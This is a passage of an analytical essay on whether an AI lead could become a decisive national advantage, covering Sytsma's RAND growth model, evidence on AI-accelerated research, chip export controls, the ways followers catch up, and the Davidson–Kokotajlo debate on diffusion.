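The technology equation uses the smaller of Δz and Δh because a country learns only from AI that it has the hardware to run.

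| Symbol | Meaning | Range Sytsma tries |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
| λ_x | Whether the technology gap closes by itself (negative) or feeds itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ_z | How fast the deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ_h | How fast the hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
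| β | How much using AI at scale improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much higher income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

If λ_x is −0.14 and nothing else acts on the technology gap, the gap halves in five years. Some of the ranges have a historical basis. For example, Sytsma bases the range for λ_z on the spread of smartphones and the range for λ_h on the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. No comparable basis exists for β and ρ, so he uses ranges from no effect to a very strong one.

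The head start lasts between three months and two years and then fades. A larger head start widens every later gap, but the other parameters determine whether those gaps eventually grow or shrink.

### Three ways for a lead to grow

The fastest way for a lead to compound is self-improving AI, where λ_x is positive. Better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, so whoever has the better technology also improves it faster, and the gap widens.

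A lead can also grow by learning from deployment. Wider use of AI produces data and experience, which improve the technology, and better technology leads to wider use. When hardware is plentiful, this loop makes the lead grow if

βρ > λ_x λ_z.

When both λs are negative, their product is positive and measures how strongly the two gaps tend to close. The lead can therefore grow even though each gap would shrink on its own.

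When hardware is scarce, reinvestment takes over. The leader spends its extra income on chips and power stations, runs more AI on them, learns from that, and earns more. With fast capital, the lead grows if

βμ > λ_x(λ_h + μ).

This test comes from following a lead once around the loop. A steady technology gap of one unit supports a hardware gap of μ ÷ −(λ_h + μ), and each unit of hardware gap supports a technology gap of β ÷ −λ_x. If the product of these two fractions is greater than one, the lead is larger after one loop than it was at the start.

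In Sytsma's "stable gap" case, λ_x and λ_h are −0.15, β is 0.2 and μ is 0.05. One unit of technology gap supports half a unit of hardware gap, and that half unit supports two-thirds of a unit of technology gap, so the lead fades. The two sides of the inequality are 0.010 and 0.015. His "development flywheel" case has stronger imitation, with both λs at −0.2, but much stronger learning, with β at 0.9 and μ at 0.1. The two sides are then 0.09 and 0.02, so one unit of technology gap supports 4.5 units through the same loop, and the lead grows.

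The test in RAND's second chapter matches the derivation in its Appendix A. For a lead to fade, the appendix also requires that λ_x + λ_h + μ be negative and that τ be larger than λ_z. The stable gap meets both conditions. For slow capital, the appendix gives a longer set of conditions, one of which appears to contain an algebraic error. Corrected or not, it gives the same dividing line for every combination in Sytsma's ranges, so slow investment delays a growing lead but cannot turn it into a fading one.

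The equations also show how quickly each of Sytsma's four illustrative cases moves in the long run.

| Case | βμ | λ_x(λ_h + μ) | What happens to the gap in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.0005 | 0.060 | Halves every 3 years |
| Stable gap | 0.010 | 0.015 | Halves every 32 years |
| Development flywheel | 0.090 | 0.020 | Doubles every 4.5 years |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.015 | 0.005 | Doubles every 3.5 years |

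Doubling the logarithm of a lead squares the lead. In the flywheel case, a threefold lead becomes ninefold after four and a half years and 81-fold after nine. In the stable case the gap shrinks, but it takes 32 years to halve, so a follower might not notice.

The stable gap also fades only because hardware is scarce. With plentiful hardware, a lead grows if βρ > λ_x λ_z, which holds here (0.08 > 0.0225), so the same lead would grow. A chip shortage can thus protect the follower, but the model's test for a shortage is crude because it compares the gap in deployment with the gap in hardware, instead of each country's use of AI with its own hardware. Two countries with idle data centres would count as short of hardware if the leader's lead in using AI exceeded its lead in owning chips.

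### Four thousand simulations

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with parameters drawn at random from the ranges, half with fast capital and half with slow. About 21% of the runs converged, and about 51% reached a hundredfold gap in income per head within twenty years. The remaining 28% diverged so slowly that after twenty years the leader was on average only 30% richer, which few people would call decisive.

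A hundredfold gap would give the leader 99% of the two blocs' joint output if their populations were equal. To open that gap in two decades, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. The model has only two blocs, so the leader would have 99% of world output only if they make up the whole world.

The 51% is the share of Sytsma's sampled assumptions that lead to this outcome, not the probability that it will happen. That share depends mostly on the range he chose for λ_x. He draws λ_x uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it is positive in 62.5% of draws. A positive λ_x guarantees divergence, because the right-hand side of both inequalities then cannot be positive. His choice of range therefore guaranteed that well over half of the runs would diverge.

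Self-improving AI was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, or 96%. An even draw should produce about 2,500 runs with a positive λ_x and 1,500 with a negative one. So about 78% of the runs with self-improving AI reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5.5% of the others. Anyone who prefers a different chance p that λ_x is positive can recalculate the overall share as

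0.78p + 0.055(1 − p).

The share falls from 51% to 24% if p is 25%, and to 13% if p is 10%. Both results still use Sytsma's ranges for everything else, including how large a positive λ_x could be.

His upper limit of 0.50 for λ_x comes from a rough calculation. He starts with an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, or grows by 1.4 logarithmic units a year. He supposes that automated research would quadruple that rate, adding 4.2 units a year. He then assumes that half of this addition matters to the wider economy and that a quarter of that half stays out of the follower's reach, which leaves about 0.5.

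But this figure is the speed at which the gap would widen, whereas λ_x is the extra speed per unit of existing gap. The two are equal only when the gap is one unit, which means the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. The difference matters because an advantage in speed would end once the follower automated its own research, while a positive λ_x keeps the lead compounding.

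Sytsma also keeps λ_x constant for twenty years. If λ_x is 0.25, the middle of the positive range, and the initial technology lead is 28%, then without any other feedback the leader's technology is about twice as good as the follower's after four years and 150 times as good after twelve. After twenty years it is more than ten million billion times as good, which cannot be a serious forecast. How long self-reinforcement lasts therefore matters about as much as whether it starts. Sytsma acknowledges that the gap could settle at a very large but finite size if catching up became easier as the gap widened.

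The length of the head start had a modest effect. With fast capital, extending it from three months to two years raised the share of runs reaching a hundredfold gap from 46% to 62%, but the share that converged stayed close to 20%.

### Acting after the gap has opened

Sytsma then tested what a follower could do. He took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, went back to the moment when the leader became five times as rich as the follower, changed some of the parameters and ran the model from there.

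One package, "full-stack denial", represents restrictions on the leader's advanced chips and on the supply chains and infrastructure it needs to expand. "Ecosystem containment" represents keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards, purchasing rules and restrictions on platform access.

| Intervention | Hundredfold gap averted, with self-improving AI | Hundredfold gap averted, without it |
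|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Where strong denial failed, it delayed the hundredfold gap by 1.3 years on average with self-improving AI, and by 6.9 years without it.

The results against self-improving AI are poor partly because Sytsma assumes governments can do little about it. Strong denial in his model lowers λ_x by 0.06, so a value of 0.25 falls only to 0.19 and the lead keeps compounding. Shutting the leader's largest data centres would presumably have a larger effect, but he does not model that. The success rate without self-improving AI comes from only about eighty runs.

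The success of strong denial in those runs also fits badly with the definition of a decisive economic advantage. If a follower could fall five times behind and still prevent the hundredfold gap, the leader's advantage was not yet decisive. It may be more accurate to say that an advantage based on reinvestment becomes decisive only if the follower lacks the tools to interrupt it.

Denying supplies to the leader works if the follower controls something the leader needs, but the follower may well lack that control. The United States both leads in AI computing and restricts chip exports, so China would need a comparable hold over American supplies to use this strategy.

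Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results support this in runs with self-improving AI, where strong denial prevents about a quarter of hundredfold gaps if it starts early enough. The support is weaker in the other runs, where strong denial works about equally well from any of the earlier starting points and succeeds three times as often as weak denial.

### What the model leaves out

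Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so his model has none of the weak links that could hold back growth. He relaxes this assumption in Appendix B and finds that a decisive advantage remains possible. He argues that as AI becomes dominant, the economy behaves more and more as if AI were a perfect substitute.

That holds only if the elasticity of substitution between people and AI is above one. If it is below one, as in the weak-link example with an elasticity of 0.5, extra AI can add to the workforce only up to a ceiling. Once both countries are near that ceiling, the leader gains almost nothing by deploying more AI. It could still gain from better technology, which in the model raises the productivity of both people and AI, so the ceiling limits only part of what could produce a hundredfold gap.

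The model also leaves out alliances and war. A follower five times poorer than its rival might pool its resources with other countries, or attack before the gap grew larger. The threat of either could change the leader's behaviour. Apart from movements of capital, the model omits trade too. Trade could spread the benefits of the leader's AI, or give the follower control over a component that the leader cannot replace. Sytsma says the results show the direction and strength of competitive pressures, and warns against using them as forecasts.

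### Does AI research feed itself?

With so much depending on λ_x, the most useful evidence is about whether AI progress now speeds itself up. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out a test. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps getting faster even when the number of researchers, the computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. This requires

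(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability) > 1.

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining scores from many benchmarks, and it rises by about 4.5 points when algorithmic efficiency doubles. With a return of about 1, acceleration is therefore self-sustaining if 4.5 extra points are enough to double research productivity, or about 15% per point.

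The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Early studies found no clear gain in engineers' productivity from AI, but Anthropic's engineers more recently reported a fourfold gain. Spread over the 16 points, that is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues, who think the engineers probably overestimated the gain, conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining but that the effect is getting stronger.

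The margin could disappear if algorithmic efficiency is growing faster than assumed. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, it grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research effort, that would lower the threshold to about 7% per point, below the 9% they calculate. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months.

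Anthropic's assessments changed during 2026. Its *When AI builds itself*, from June, describes a trend towards AI that can design its successor without help, but states that this has not happened and is not inevitable. In July, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Opus 5, was not close to replacing its research staff and did not cross the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI.

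More recent evidence points to a substantial speed-up. METR, the non-profit where Cunningham works, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Its main estimate, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. It found no convincing sign of a major bottleneck in the next year, but also found that AI cannot yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

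Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions as a way to protect commercial secrets and avoid showing other developers how to go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much.

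A doubling of speed does not by itself show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because a company can also go faster by devoting more computing power to AI researchers. In METR's staff survey, employees using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The step between the two models would pass Cunningham and colleagues' test if the reports are accurate and the models are less than 4.5 points apart on the index. However, the scores are not public, and the reports come from informal polls. Employees' labour is also only one part of research effort, so doubling their productivity would less than double total research effort.

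Forecasters' expectations vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues report that in a METR survey from August 2025, experts gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute (computing power combined with algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029, while forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. If similar odds applied to λ_x being positive, between 11% and 20% of RAND's simulations would produce hundredfold gaps. These forecasts predate the 2026 evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) is much more alarmed by METR's results. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates may be wrong or that bottlenecks may appear.

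Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be too narrow to produce an economic lead. AI might become very good at writing software and solving mathematical problems, where a computer can check the answer quickly, while improving slowly at messier work. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They also expect growth spurts that stop when AI reaches a part of research it cannot improve. For example, if training has two equally costly steps and AI makes one of them free, the total cost falls by half and then stops falling. Neither pattern would fit well with a λ_x that stays positive for twenty years and applies to the whole economy.

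AI progress can also feed itself without the leader's advantage doing so. METR studied one American company, so its result cannot show whether that company, or the United States, is pulling further ahead. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several organisations whose discoveries reach one another, and finds that AI progress as a whole can become self-amplifying even when no organisation could achieve this alone. Everyone then speeds up, and the sharing that drives this acceleration also helps the follower keep pace. For λ_x to be positive, the leader's discoveries would have to speed up its own research faster than they reached its rivals.

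## Whether other countries could copy, buy or steal their way back

Followers in AI currently trail the leaders by months. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

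Epoch AI compares released models, so it may understate the gap between laboratories, because a company can use a model internally for months before selling access. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*. If American companies held their models back for three months longer than Chinese ones, a four-month lag between releases would be a seven-month lag between laboratories. Benchmarks can also overstate the ability of a follower's model if it was trained for the test. Even so, the lag is surprisingly short for a country with less than a quarter of the leader's computing power, and followers could be making up the difference in several ways.

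### How capability reaches a follower

Published methods are the easiest kind of help for a rival to get. A paper saves a rival the work of finding out which ideas fail, and even an announcement without details shows that an approach works. In September 2024 OpenAI published a graph showing that its o1 model gave better answers when it used more computing power before replying. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, and published the method, so American researchers could learn from it too.

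A government could order its companies to keep their methods secret, as they already do with many of their most valuable ones. But secrecy would slow the country's own researchers, who learn from each other's papers, and it could not easily hide what a product does. China also depends less on American research than it used to. A working paper cited by the Council on Foreign Relations estimates that by 2022 China produced more than 35% of publications in top-tier journals, more than the United States or the European Union.

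A country that is behind can download open-weight models instead of training its own. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model without its maker's help. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. As long as companies keep releasing such models, any country with enough chips to run them is only about four months behind the leader, even if it has never trained a large model.

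The US government could forbid American companies to release model weights, but many of the strongest open models are Chinese. American policymakers have also discussed restricting Chinese models, as Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). That would keep the models away from American users but would not make them less capable.

A follower can also use a technique called distillation, in which it sends a rival's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This costs much less than developing the same skills from scratch. OpenAI claimed in early 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. DeepSeek later denied that its R1 model had learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect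 more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. These accusations come from competitors and do not show how much of the Chinese models' ability came from distillation.

Companies can make distillation harder by hiding a model's reasoning and checking who their customers are, and a government could require both. To stop it completely, a company would have to keep its best model to itself and give up the revenue from selling access to it. Distillation is also more useful for catching up than for overtaking, because a follower that trains on a rival's answers learns mostly what the rival can already do.

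Staff carry knowledge that never appears in papers, such as which training runs failed and why. In the summer of 2025 Meta hired a group of researchers away from OpenAI and other American rivals, so secrets can move between companies in weeks. Governments can use visas and security rules to limit movement between countries, but they may drive away people they need. Around 37% of the world's top AI researchers now work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. If the trend of the past ten years continues, Chinese organisations could employ more than twice as many as American ones by 2028. If the United States then turned away Chinese researchers, it would protect some secrets but add to China's larger pool of talent.

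Stealing a leading model's weights would bring the largest gain in one step. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. RAND researchers concluded in 2024 that no company could yet protect its weights from the best-funded operations of the most capable states. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a leading model's weights, though neither the thief nor the victim would have much reason to announce one. The best-known recent conviction, of a former Google engineer in January 2026, concerned secrets about chips and data centres.

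A country that steals a model can use it immediately if it has the chips to run it, but it doesn't learn how to build the next one. The stolen model stays useful for a long time if capability doubles every year, but if capability doubles every month, the country has to steal again within weeks.

Theft is probably the route a government could do most to block, because the weights are kept in a small number of places that it can guard. Export law is less useful, partly because a thief would not apply for a licence. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which introduced controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally removed the control on weights in November 2026, according to Holland &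 Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Finally, a follower can buy AI services, machines and chips. An AI service makes its economy more productive without teaching it how the model works, but its engineers can take apart a machine such as a robot or a phone. Chips are currently the most important purchase, and the one governments have tried hardest to stop.

### American chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies responded partly by renting computing time from data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand that had bought the chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes this arrangement, which appeared to be legal. Singh reports an Institute for Progress estimate that rented chips could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year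 later. ChinaTalk's count is roughly consistent with this, at 2.8 million H100-equivalents with rented chips and about two million without them.

The United States loosened the controls before tightening them again. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip older than its best, in return for 25% of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. The Federal Register (2026) published the conditions in January. Sellers could ship China at most half as many of a given chip as they had shipped to US customers, buyers had to screen their own users, and an independent laboratory had to test every shipment.

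Companies asked for permission to send China 3.4 million chips, and officials approved 879,868, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). If all the approved chips arrived and each matched an H100, they would add more than 40% to the computing power inside China. But in July the official in charge of export controls told Congress that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Inquisitr's November report gives no later delivery figure.

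Screening buyers has proved difficult. A Chinese university with close ties to the armed forces bought Nvidia H200 chips in October despite being on an American blacklist, according to a Reuters report cited in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). The Business Times reports that on 1 December Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the month before, conceded under oath that some of the company's chips had been diverted to China. He said Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

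The current rules date from November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extends the controls to rented computing. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing to companies that have their headquarters or parent company in China. A data centre that already does so has 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the risk of diversion is high, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements.

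The limit on rented computing is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An H100 chip is rated at about 15,800, so a Chinese company can rent the equivalent of about 760 of them from a data centre, or a linked group of data centres, before the rule applies. That is enough to run models for many customers but far too little to train a leading one. A company could try to split its work among many unconnected suppliers, and enforcement would then depend on each supplier knowing who its customers really are.

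The rule may also be challenged in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau used to advise that providing computing power as a service was outside its authority, and that it had supported a bill in Congress to extend that authority. Congress is considering several bills that would prevent the president from trading away controls. One would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, and another would require chips to report their location.

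The effect of the controls is hard to measure because nobody knows how China would have done without them. They have probably helped keep China's share of world computing at 16% or less. The Council on Foreign Relations judges that the shortage of leading chips has held back China's ability to train frontier models at scale. But the controls have not produced a large gap between Chinese and American models.

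A rough calculation shows how a follower with far less computing power can be only months behind the leader. Suppose it has a quarter of the leader's computing power and learns the same methods. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, the follower can match the leader's old results after about 15 months. If they cut it to a tenth each year, the follower needs about seven months. The measured lag is about seven months or less. This may be because efficiency is rising quickly, because distillation is replacing some of the computing, or because Chinese companies are spending a larger part of their computing power on training.

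The present lag is also weak evidence of what strict controls would do, because so much computing has got past the existing ones. Epoch AI's median estimate implies that smuggled chips make up about a third of the computing inside China. If chips rented abroad provide a quarter of all the computing Chinese companies use, then roughly half of that total got past the controls. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies trained their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. If he is right, Chinese laboratories have stayed close behind while using American hardware, and have not shown that they could do so without it.

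Over a longer period, controls could strengthen the country they target. Huang argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market where it can grow and improve its chips. Nvidia has an obvious interest in making this argument, but protected industries have caught up this way before. If AI progress takes decades, a strong Chinese chip industry in the 2030s could undo everything the controls gained, but if an intelligence explosion happens in the next few years, Huawei would have little time to catch up.

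### Inputs that other countries control

The leading country also has to buy inputs from others. Council on Foreign Relations research identifies several inputs that one country or company dominates, and a country that controls one of them can slow the leader down even if it has no hope of matching it.

| Input | Who controls it | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker | Every maker of leading chips |
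| Leading AI chips | TSMC in Taiwan makes the vast majority | Mainly the United States |
| Photoresists and fluorinated polyimides, used in making chips | Japan produces about 90% | Every maker of leading chips |
| Rare earths | China dominates mining and processing | The United States and its allies |
| Helium, used for cooling and chip manufacture | Qatar is a major supplier | Chip makers, if ships cannot leave the Gulf |

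American allies or partners control most of these inputs, so the inputs would do more to restrain a Chinese lead than an American one. The Match Act, a bill before Congress, would press allies to stop servicing chip-making machines in China. China's leverage comes from minerals. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November 2026, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Shipments of rare earths remained far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026).

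A supplier's power over the leader depends on how long the leader would need to replace what it supplies, compared with the length of the lead. TSMC has committed $165 billion to factories in Arizona, yet the Council on Foreign Relations expects the American share of leading-edge chip manufacturing to reach only about 28% by 2032. If replacing a supplier takes six years, a six-month lead could easily end first. The leader could stockpile supplies, and advanced AI might shorten the search for substitutes, but the leader would still have to build the mines and factories.

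Using this power also hurts the country that has it. The Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan earn a great deal from selling to the leader, and Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence. Whenever China cuts off supplies, it loses export income and encourages other countries to develop their own mines. Threats to cut off supplies therefore work better for getting a deal, such as a share of the leader's AI, than for stopping the leader. Suppliers would also have to act before the leader had stocked up or found a substitute, and at that point the leader might not yet look dangerous.

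### Would copying speed up too?

If followers stay a fixed time behind the leader, the ratio of the leader's capability to theirs grows as progress speeds up. That ratio is 2^(lag / doubling time). With a lag of four months and capability that doubles once a year, the leader is 1.26 times as capable. If progress became twelve times as fast, so that capability doubled every month, the ratio would depend on how much faster copying became.

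| Speed-up in copying | New lag | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 16 times |
| 4 times | 1 month | 2 times |
| 12 times | 10 days | 1.26 times |

Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about which row is more realistic. Kokotajlo argues in their LessWrong exchange that people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed. If the leader's research ran a hundred times as fast as today, he says, German engineers would still need months or years to understand a new machine, and that machine would be obsolete before they could build their own.

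He also expects leaks to become rarer. Today thousands of people know something valuable about how the best models work, and any of them can talk, change jobs or take a bribe. Once AI does the research, the number of people with the important knowledge could fall to almost zero, and a human spy could no longer join the research staff. He thinks a company could stop its AI systems from leaking much more easily than it could keep a whole industry of people quiet, and that its better AI would also defend it against hackers.

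Davidson agrees that spying would decline, but doubts that spies and hackers account for much diffusion even now. He thinks the publicity and sales around o1 mattered more. He also points out that the follower would have AI too. Copying a product should be easier than inventing one, because the product provides clues, so if AI makes invention a hundred times as fast, he sees no reason why it should speed up copying any less.

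Kokotajlo answers that the two sides would not have equally good AI. In the AI 2027 scenario, a project six months behind during the fastest period still has AI that falls short of the best human researchers, while the leader's AI is far beyond them. Davidson estimates this gap at about a millionfold difference in effective compute, comparable to a thousand times as many researchers who each think four times as fast and are much smarter. Effective compute would have to double roughly every nine days to open such a gap in six months. He accepts that in that case Germany might well copy too slowly, even with the help of Chinese AI.

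The argument about leaks therefore depends heavily on how fast progress becomes. It also has a weakness at any speed, because a company that replaces its researchers with AI has fewer people who might talk but keeps its whole research staff in a file that someone could steal. A follower that stole the file would have the same researchers, although it would still need the computing power to run many copies of them. AI has also not yet replaced human researchers, as METR's findings at Anthropic show.

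Davidson's remaining objection is that the follower could still catch up if the leader needed many more years to build its new factories. He expects a burst of software progress to run out at some point, and six months later the follower would have AI about as good as the leader's. Kokotajlo thinks the leader would by then have more than half of the world's useful productive capacity and could refuse to trade.

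A country that starts with a quarter of the world's factories and machines would have to triple them relative to everyone else's to reach half. If the rest of the world added none, the country would have to double its own every 3.8 months to get there in six months. If it doubled them once a year, as Davidson expects just after AGI, it would have about 32% after six months, and a follower would still have time to catch up.

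Kokotajlo also expects the leader to use its few months to slow its rivals through sabotage or political manoeuvres. Davidson considers a monopoly prolonged in this way the strongest counterargument. But this route to dominance would no longer be peaceful, and the rivals could respond in kind.

### Where the new machines would be built

Davidson's main reason to expect diffusion is that most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials lie outside whichever country leads in AI. An American company with superintelligent AI would have vast amounts of mental work to sell but relatively few machines and workers to carry out its plans, so it would earn more by working with other countries. Its AI might guide workers in a German factory through building a new kind of robot, and those robots would then be in Germany. Since each generation of robots would build the next, production could remain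 spread around the world.

The American government could forbid such sales. That would lower American income in order to raise the country's share of world income, and Chinese companies might take the customers. Davidson thinks a coalition trying to exclude authoritarian states, or a small group that had seized power in a coup, might accept that loss. Current American policy conflicts with such a ban in one respect, because the White House wants American AI to spread through exports.

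The country where a machine is located does not necessarily get most of the benefit from it. Kokotajlo compares the German factories to those that European colonisers built in Africa, America and India, which did not make the local population powerful. The comparison is imperfect because Germany has a working government that can tax or seize a factory. Suppose the German factory produces 100 and pays 60 of it to an American company for AI. German GDP counts only the value the factory adds after paying for that service, so most of the gain would be recorded in American GDP. If several AI companies competed for the contract, the payment might fall from 60 to 10, and Germany would keep most of the gain.

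The leading country's ability to stay ahead depends partly on how concentrated its AI industry is. Davidson notes that a single American company that both owned the best AI and developed the new products would refuse to let German firms use its AI to copy them. Competing AI companies would have less reason to refuse, because the products would belong to someone else. Even without copying, a factory full of robots would give its host country something to bargain with, unless the robots stopped working when the American company withdrew its AI.

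### Does the inventor or the adopter gain more?

All of these arguments assume that being first with the best AI brings power. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the technologies that matter most are general-purpose ones, such as electricity and computers, whose benefits arrive over decades as the whole economy learns to use them. He thinks the winner is the country that spreads the technology most widely, whereas the usual account is that a country rises by dominating a new industry and collecting the profits while others catch up. How widely a country spreads a technology, he says, depends mainly on how many ordinary engineers and technicians it trains.

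He supports this with three cases. In the first industrial revolution, Britain had many skilled mechanics who could install and adapt machines across trades, while France was strong in advanced science. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. In the late twentieth century, Japan excelled in semiconductors and consumer electronics but did not overtake the United States, where more of the economy adopted computers.

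If Ding is right, a four-month lag in models matters much less than differences in adoption, and the United States does not clearly lead in adoption. It ranks 24th in the share of people using generative AI, well behind the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, according to Microsoft figures that the Council on Foreign Relations cites. The measure counts everyone who used AI at all, so it shows little about how much work AI does. China's government has made rapid adoption an explicit aim, although Ding has argued that China is better at inventing technologies than at spreading them.

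*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reaches a similar conclusion for AI in general. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products, which can go no faster than people and organisations change. Factories needed about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings around small motors instead of one large steam engine. If AI adoption takes as long, a four-month lag in models is less than 1% of that time.

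Copying a technology does not guarantee that a country will use it well. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. They found that new technologies have reached poor countries sooner and sooner, but that the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries use them has widened. Open-weight models may follow the same pattern, reaching every country within months but being used most in those with reliable electricity, good data and capital to invest. That would widen the gap between rich and poor countries much more than the gap between the United States and China, because China has all three.

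In Ding's three cases, people had to learn the skills that new technologies required. If AGI could do the work of engineers and technicians, a country would no longer need to spend decades training them, and its adoption of AGI would depend on how much AI it could run and how quickly it could build machines. Existing companies might still be slow to change, but new ones designed around AI could take their customers. Unlike electricity, AGI could by definition do most of the work of setting up a company or redesigning a factory. Laws, customers' habits and construction times would still cause delays. The historical record is therefore good evidence about the AI that countries are adopting now, but much weaker evidence about AI that could manage its own adoption.

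## Whether an AI lead would become a military lead

An AI lead becomes a military lead only if better models give a country better weapons, more weapons or better decisions about using them before rivals catch up. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects AGI to give the country that develops it some kind of military advantage. For *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI study, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures, many of whom thought the outcome would depend mainly on how well armed forces adopt AI. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made the similar point that an army that cannot absorb AI will not benefit from it, however much is available.

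### Four routes from AI to military power

| Route | What AI speeds up | What stays slow |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons research | Discovery and design | Testing, procurement and training |
| Cyberattack | Finding flaws and combining them into an attack | Getting into closed networks and staying hidden |
| Mass production of autonomous weapons | Guidance and coordination software | Building factories and securing parts |
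| Intelligence and planning | Sorting data, choosing targets and drawing up plans | Replacing ammunition, and learning when to trust the plans |

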